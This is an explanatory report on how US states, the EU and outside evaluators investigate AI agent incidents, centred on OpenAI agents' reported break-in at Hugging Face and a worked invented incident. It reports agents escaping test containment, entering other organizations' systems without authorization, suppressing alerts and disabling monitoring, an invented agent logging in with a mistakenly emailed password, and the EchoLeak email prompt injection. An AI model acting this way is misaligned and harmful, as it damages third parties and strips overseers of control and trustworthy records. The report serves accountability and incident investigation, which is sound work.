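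| Policies for evaluations | All material on how OpenAI keeps its tests safe, and on any past or current tests of advanced hacking | 2 |

Some of the requests come in pairs. OpenAI must first describe its precautions in writing, then produce the related documents. If, for example, the company writes that an engineer watched the test around the clock, but the staff schedule lists nobody on duty at the weekend, Alabama will know the answer is false.

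Alabama's lawyers defined the intrusion by reference to OpenAI's post as it stood on August 6 and Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on August 19, so neither company could change the scope of the demand by editing a web page. They also included any other unauthorized access by OpenAI's models in July 2026. This fixes the problem in the earlier letter, because OpenAI cannot withhold records by arguing that they concern a different agent or victim.

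The request for the names of worried employees is more awkward because it makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics. It has no start date and is not limited to the July test. Investigators want the names because a dated warning is the best proof that a company knew of a risk. The August letter demands that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, but that would help only if the company complied. Alabama could have reduced the risk to those employees by inviting them to contact its office directly.

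Other requests are too broad to take literally. "All materials" relating to the unreleased model could cover nearly everything its developers wrote, and arguably a copy of the model itself. Under the subpoena's standard instructions, OpenAI would have to deliver all of this on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive. No sensible investigator would want to receive an experimental model with advanced hacking skills that way. Alabama might reasonably want to run the model under supervision on OpenAI's premises, but the subpoena does not ask for that.

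### A consumer law for a break-in

Alabama issued the subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the state wanted to learn whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had broken that act or other consumer-protection laws.

The act fits this case awkwardly because the known victim was a company that hosts AI models, and at least one of the models involved was not yet on sale. To bring a consumer case, a state would probably have to argue that OpenAI misled its customers about how carefully it works. Yet none of the 16 requests specifically covers what OpenAI had told customers about its testing. Investigators can easily find published promises without a subpoena, but not the drafts and related emails, which could show whether anyone at the company knew a promise was untrue.

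### Records that no longer exist

The subpoena forbids OpenAI to destroy or lose anything relevant, and the company must tell Alabama immediately if it does. For each document it no longer has, OpenAI must give the author, recipients, date, title and contents, and say where the document went and why. If someone destroyed the document, OpenAI must also say who did it, when, how and why.

Investigators can learn from a missing file because these instructions require OpenAI to account for it. A company representative must also swear that the search was complete and that nobody has concealed or falsified anything, and must list everyone who can testify about how OpenAI assembled its answers.

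AI agents create a problem that lawyers did not consider when they developed such instructions. Boone reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If monitoring was off for an hour, there may be no log of that hour to destroy, and OpenAI could truthfully say it has none. An investigator would do better to ask for a list of every period in which monitoring failed and compare it with the times of the incidents.

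The subpoena also refers to whoever destroys a record as a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organization. If an agent deleted a log, OpenAI would have no obvious person to name, though it would still have to report the loss and how it happened.

Alabama does not appear to have published OpenAI's answers or said whether they arrived on time.

### What METR could see in six days

While the subpoena was pending, outsiders were already examining the incident with OpenAI's cooperation. On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR's staff investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, who worked under contract. They report working on OpenAI's premises over a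 total of six days.

The METR team studied what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Its report complements the subpoena, which mostly concerns OpenAI's staff, precautions and policies. A state lawyer who received the agents' logs would need help interpreting them. The METR team had that expertise, but it could not compel anyone to hand over records or testify under oath.

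OpenAI also had some control over the boundaries. In his summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) points out that OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13. The full report covers a longer period, starting on June 26. This matters because preparations or warning signs may come before what a company chooses to call the incident.

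OpenAI could redact the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions they marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but it is more credible than the same assurance would be from OpenAI, whose conduct was in question.

Six days is a short time for an event that involved so many agents. METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar misbehavior, and judge whether the developer's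 planned fixes would address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

Alabama's list also doesn't mention training by name, though the request about the unreleased model would cover that model's training records. This omission may not matter for a consumer-protection case about careless containment, but it matters much more to anyone who has to decide what OpenAI should change.

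### How California's inquiry became a lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement in which the company made security commitments. One was an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. An obvious first question for his investigators was what the committee wrote about the models in the July test.

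Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. On October 1 his office said it had issued a subpoena with additional questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Bonta Issues Subpoena to OpenAI over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The text of California's subpoena is not public, unlike that of Alabama's. By then the Federal Trade Commission was conducting its own inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware, which had also approved the restructuring, had subpoenaed OpenAI too.

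California sued on November 16, about six weeks after announcing its subpoena. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models’ Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* that it was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks.

California seems to have sued quickly because it had received so little from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of stonewalling. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, California sued partly to get evidence that an investigation normally collects first. A lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order the release of documents, but the state had to write its allegations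 before seeing most of OpenAI's internal records.

### What California claims

The suit makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. California alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was breaking its internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. As in the chatbot lawsuits, the main evidence would be the company's promises, policies and records.

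The second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as safety. Traditional examples include a polluted river and a blocked road. California argues that any service that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

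This claim is less certain because the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, is over, and OpenAI could argue that it harmed particular organizations rather than the public. California therefore needs to show a continuing danger, and its best evidence is the number of other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

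Eighty losses of control would be extraordinary if they were all break-ins at other organizations. But a company might also record a loss of control when an agent ignores an instruction and changes a setting on a test machine, and 80 of those among a very large number of tests would be much less alarming. To assess the danger, a court would need to know what happened in each incident, how serious it was and how many tests OpenAI ran. California says the company withheld those details.

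### What the state wants from the court

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and wants the company to give up any profits from the conduct at issue. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted every Californian whom a misleading statement reached, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion. This gives the state another reason to emphasize what OpenAI told the public.

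The court order could matter more than the money, but it would be hard to write. It is harder to see how a judge would check that a company has made its tests of experimental models safe than that it has cleaned up a polluted river, especially if nobody has established why the agents misbehaved. The court may need the kind of investigation into causes that METR proposes before it can decide what to order.

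### OpenAI's answer, and what nobody has proved

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

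The first point has some support, since Novak Jones reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed a series of breakouts by agents. But according to the same report, the companies often disclosed them weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, which weakens the claim of transparency. A charge of deception also depends on what OpenAI said and knew, so it is no defense that other companies have the same problem.

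Pusateri described constructive engagement, while California described stonewalling. This dispute over cooperation should be easier to settle, because a judge can compare what the state requested with what OpenAI delivered.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its system broke into Hugging Face. The rest of California's case is allegation. The state claims that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI knew its precautions were inadequate and that it misled the public. The figure of more than 80 is also California's account of what OpenAI told it. The state pleaded its facts "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before the middle of December.

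OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, since an accident can be foreseeable even if it has never happened before. The best evidence of whether OpenAI could have foreseen this one would be what its staff wrote before July. If an engineer warned in May that agents could escape from the test, and a manager went ahead anyway, California's case would be strong. If the records contain only general worries about powerful models, OpenAI could argue that it had no reason to expect this particular failure.

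California also relies on OpenAI's own publications, including the October report on disabled monitoring and a later study that found more capable models harder to supervise. That reliance may discourage other companies from publishing such findings. It also makes the subpoenas more important, because a state that can obtain internal records depends less on voluntary disclosures.

### Arizona's criminal investigation

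Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She told reporters that her office had contacted banks in the state and was looking at whether anyone was violating Arizona law. She would not name the banks or the other companies, according to *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (Thomas, 2026).

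The word "apparent" leaves open whether agents got into any Arizona bank, and Thomas notes that a criminal investigation may not lead to charges. A criminal case would also be harder to win than a civil one, because prosecutors must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most crimes, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. An agent cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove what the company or its employees intended, or which risks they knew about and ignored.

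## What do the earlier cases imply for responding to frontier-model failures?

Arizona's prosecutors must find out what the agents did before they can ask what anyone at OpenAI intended. Investigators in the consumer cases seldom had to establish what had happened. When a lender refused a loan, both sides agreed on the refusal and argued about the reason. But after an AI agent fails, even the company that built it may not know what happened, in what order, or how many times.

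### How the two kinds of case differ

| | Automated decision about a person | Failure of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | One of a few fixed results, such as a refusal or a credit limit | Text, images or actions of almost any kind |
| What investigators can compare it with | Everyone who applied | Conversations, tasks or single actions, with no agreed unit |
| The main record | Inputs, score and outcome, in one row of a table | A transcript that may run to thousands of steps |
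| How long the model stays the same | Often months | Sometimes weeks, with changes to its instructions in between |

The biggest difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. New York could test Goldman's lending for bias because it had a list of nearly 400,000 applicants. Suppose a developer records 12 unauthorized logins by its agents in one year and 30 in the next. If the agents carried out one million tasks in the first year and ten million in the second, the rate fell from 12 per million tasks to 3. But the rates would be hard to compare if the tasks became longer or the developer got better at detecting such logins. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that there is no agreed way to analyze incident data or compare them over time.

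Even the number of incidents is uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If one flaw lets 300 agents into the same computer system, a company could honestly report either 1 incident or 300. This is partly why California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is hard to interpret.

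A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, whereas an agent may misbehave in one run out of 1,000. Investigators who want a 95% chance of seeing that behavior even once need about 3,000 runs:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Investigators also need access to the version of the model that caused the problem. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator who tested only a later version could have missed the problem.

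The questions about a company's conduct apply to frontier developers with little change. Whatever the model did, investigators can ask the developer whether it tested the model and assessed the risks, as they asked Earnest and X.

### An invented incident, from first report to closure

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model and can read the wholesaler's email and use a web browser. A dental clinic complains that someone logged in to its accounts system overnight and approved three of the wholesaler's invoices for payment. The wholesaler finds that its agent did this, using a password that a clinic employee had emailed by mistake.

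The wholesaler stops the agent and alerts the developer. The clinic changes its password and blocks the payments. The wholesaler and the developer then switch off automatic deletion and copy the following records before the end of the day.

| Record to save | What investigators can learn from it later |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, whether a recent update changed its behavior, and how to rerun the task |
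| System instructions (the standing orders that the developer or customer gives the model) | Whether anyone told the agent to do this, or encouraged it by accident |
| Inputs, including requests, emails and web pages | What the user asked for, and whether an outsider had hidden instructions in something the agent read |
| Outputs, including any written reasoning | What the model produced at each step, and where it first went wrong |
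| Tool logs | Which systems the agent entered, whose password it used and what it changed |
| Monitoring alerts, and any periods when monitoring was off | Who could have known about the problem, when, and what they did |

The clinic saves its own login records too. They are especially useful because neither the wholesaler nor the developer could have altered them.

A delay of a few weeks could ruin the investigation. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If the clinic had noticed the payments after five weeks, a developer with similar rules might already have deleted the transcript.

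On Tuesday the investigators build a timeline. The agent's tool log shows one login, at 2:17 a.m. on Monday. The clinic's records show that login and two more on earlier nights. The wholesaler's software kept only the most recent session, so the investigators would have missed the two earlier logins if they had relied on its log alone.

By Friday the developer has searched 40,000 stored sessions from all its customers for logins with passwords that the user had not supplied. It finds 26, at 11 companies. It cannot search another 5,000 sessions because those customers chose not to store them. At the same rate, those sessions would include about three more cases, but this estimate is rough because customers with unusually sensitive work may be more likely to opt out of storage.

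The investigators then look for the cause. Ezell and colleagues propose three types of factor to consider. System factors are flaws in the agent's training, standing instructions or supporting software. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers stress that this term does not imply a humanlike mind.

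The clinic's case could involve all three. Eight days before the complaint, the developer had released an update that trained the model to keep going when it met an obstacle. The wholesaler had instructed the agent to get invoices paid "whatever it takes". The agent also treated having a password as permission to use it. Only the password appears in the agent's written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out what influenced a model. The investigators therefore run an experiment. They build a copy of the mailbox and a fake clinic system, then give the agent the task 200 times under each of three conditions.

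| Model version | Wholesaler's instruction | Runs with an unauthorized login |
|---|---|---|
| New | Get the invoices paid, whatever it takes | 18 of 200 |
| Old | Get the invoices paid, whatever it takes | 1 of 200 |
| New | Send a polite reminder | 5 of 200 |

Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so both the update and the instruction contributed. The experiment cannot show which part of the update was responsible. To find out, the developer would have to train several versions of the model, each without one of the changes, which could be slow and expensive.

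The developer blocks its agents from using passwords that the user has not supplied for the task, and the wholesaler rewrites its instruction. The investigators repeat the original task 3,000 times and see no unauthorized logins, though the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. They make sure the 11 companies and the owners of the systems the agents entered know what happened. They then close the case on the condition that the developer repeats the test after every update, since a later version could bring the behavior back.

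### What developers must report

No American state law on frontier models would have required a report about the clinic. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and their definitions, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, cover the same four events:

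- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

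A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model acting in one of the listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
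| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after concluding, or having enough facts reasonably to believe, that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after having enough facts reasonably to believe that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
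| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In California and New York, the penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but they would not be fined under these acts for failing to do so.

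It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition. Nothing public suggests that the break-in injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, which leaves the provision on deception. That provision could apply if any of the agents that could disable OpenAI's monitoring did so deceptively, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and it has a motive to decide that the provision doesn't apply.

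The deadlines also start at different times. In New York, the 72 hours can begin before the company reaches a formal conclusion, so it gains nothing by delaying that conclusion. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it had finished assessing the event's severity.

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. California's act requires the same. Neither act requires the developer to attach the agent's transcript or sets a minimum period for keeping it. Developers must keep the unredacted text of certain published documents for five years, but that rule does not cover the tool logs and alerts that investigators would need.

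New York can fill part of this gap. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that investigated the Apple Card, will administer the RAISE Act. New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider requiring more information after an incident. The office may also pass reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Individuals cannot sue under the act, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

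The public will learn little from the reports. Californians and others can submit one through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they can't obtain developers' reports through a public-records request. California must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, and New York must do so from 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to keep the summaries vague to avoid identifying them.

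From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its published safety framework. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But the developer writes the framework, so a company that promises little could pass easily.

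### The European Union's first demands

The European Commission's AI Office has broader powers over general-purpose models than any American state has under these reporting laws. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model taken off the market, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models even before release.

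The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. Companies that give misleading answers can be fined.

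In October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, links the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

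Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions are available in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier nonetheless said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. A recall would not affect a model that a company uses only in its own tests.

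The office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers.

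### Learning from failures that nobody must report

If developers report only the worst failures, regulators will miss most of the warnings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that a good reporting system can reveal harms regulators had not thought of, and that companies bear the cost of reporting only when something goes wrong. SB 53 is much less likely to reveal such harms because its definition of a reportable incident specifies most of the harms in advance and sets a very high threshold for them.

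Sidhu and colleagues point out that well-established safety-critical industries also collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The clinic's case would have been a near miss if the accounts system had rejected the old password. Investigators could have learned almost as much from it, because the agent would have tried the same thing for the same reasons.

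Companies cannot rely on software alone to find such events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could gather information about incidents and file reports themselves, with filters to remove spurious ones. But an agent able to disable its monitoring could also fail to report itself. Reports from other parties' agents would be more trustworthy, just as the clinic's login records were better evidence than the wholesaler's.

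Even with better reports, investigators would still have to work out the cause. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The two faults might need different fixes, and to tell which one occurred, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to its defenses.

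The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a secure system for sharing such material. Regulators who obtain it may lack the expertise to analyze it, and scientists do not yet understand well how training leads to particular failures. The framework can help investigators list possible causes and the evidence for each, but they may still be unable to tell which cause is responsible.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

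In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders longer internal access than the six days METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

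In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators already inside a company could save a great deal of time after an incident, because they know its systems and the people who run them. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their position, since a bank must admit its examiners by law and METR is at Anthropic by agreement. If a company redacts the most damaging paragraph as confidential, readers cannot judge whether the redaction was justified.

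A regulator could judge that if it received the full text. In Illinois, however, developers must keep an unredacted copy of each audit report but send the state the redacted one, according to Morrison Foerster. The attorney general would presumably have to demand the unredacted copy.

### Objections to demanding more

Developers object that investigators' demands could expose trade secrets. Training methods are valuable, and a competitor could learn a lot from a new model's change log. A regulator can keep such material private, as New York's did in the Apple Card case, but then outsiders cannot check its conclusions. Many of the facts that matter after an incident are not trade secrets, such as when an agent entered a system, how many systems it entered and whether monitoring was on.

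Disclosure can also help attackers. California's legislators exempted incident reports from public-records requests because the reports might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response. In the invented incident, a thief could use an instruction that leads the agent to log in without permission in 9% of runs. The danger falls once the developer fixes the flaw, but other companies' models may share it. Those companies need the details most, so a regulator could warn them confidentially before publishing anything.

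The hardest objection to answer is that companies may respond to liability by recording less. Ezell and colleagues note that legal uncertainty already discourages full reporting. Suppose a company thinks a report has a one-in-five chance of leading to a lawsuit that would cost $50 million. The expected cost is $10 million, ten times California's maximum penalty for failing to report. A company that hides an incident could later face a claim of deception, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations. These risks discourage a company from hiding an incident it has recorded, but they don't give it a reason to keep the transcript in the first place.

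Higher penalties for failing to report would not solve this. Regulators would do better to specify which records a developer must keep, and to draw unfavorable conclusions when those records are missing, as the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests allow. Keeping everything would put users' privacy at risk, because transcripts contain private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer for riskier work, such as when agents help with financial decisions or make purchases through a user's accounts.

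Plane crash investigations are probably a better guide than the consumer credit card cases for finding the cause of an agent's failure. Aviation investigators study rare and severe events, mainly to prevent the next one, which is why Ezell and colleagues borrow from their methods. Most of the statistical tests in the consumer cases compare groups of people and would be of little use. The consumer cases are more helpful for dealing with a company that holds nearly all the evidence and may face a lawsuit.

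The earlier cases are a poor guide to how quickly regulators should act. New York's Apple Card investigation took sixteen months, and a disputed credit limit can usually wait that long. An agent that has broken into one company's systems may break into another's the next day, so someone may have to stop it before anyone knows the cause. The wholesaler could stop its agent on the first morning because doing so only delayed some reminders. Italy's regulator did something similar when it banned ChatGPT. Stopping a model that millions of people depend on would do far more harm than pausing one agent, so a regulator would need stronger evidence of danger early in an investigation, when it has the least.
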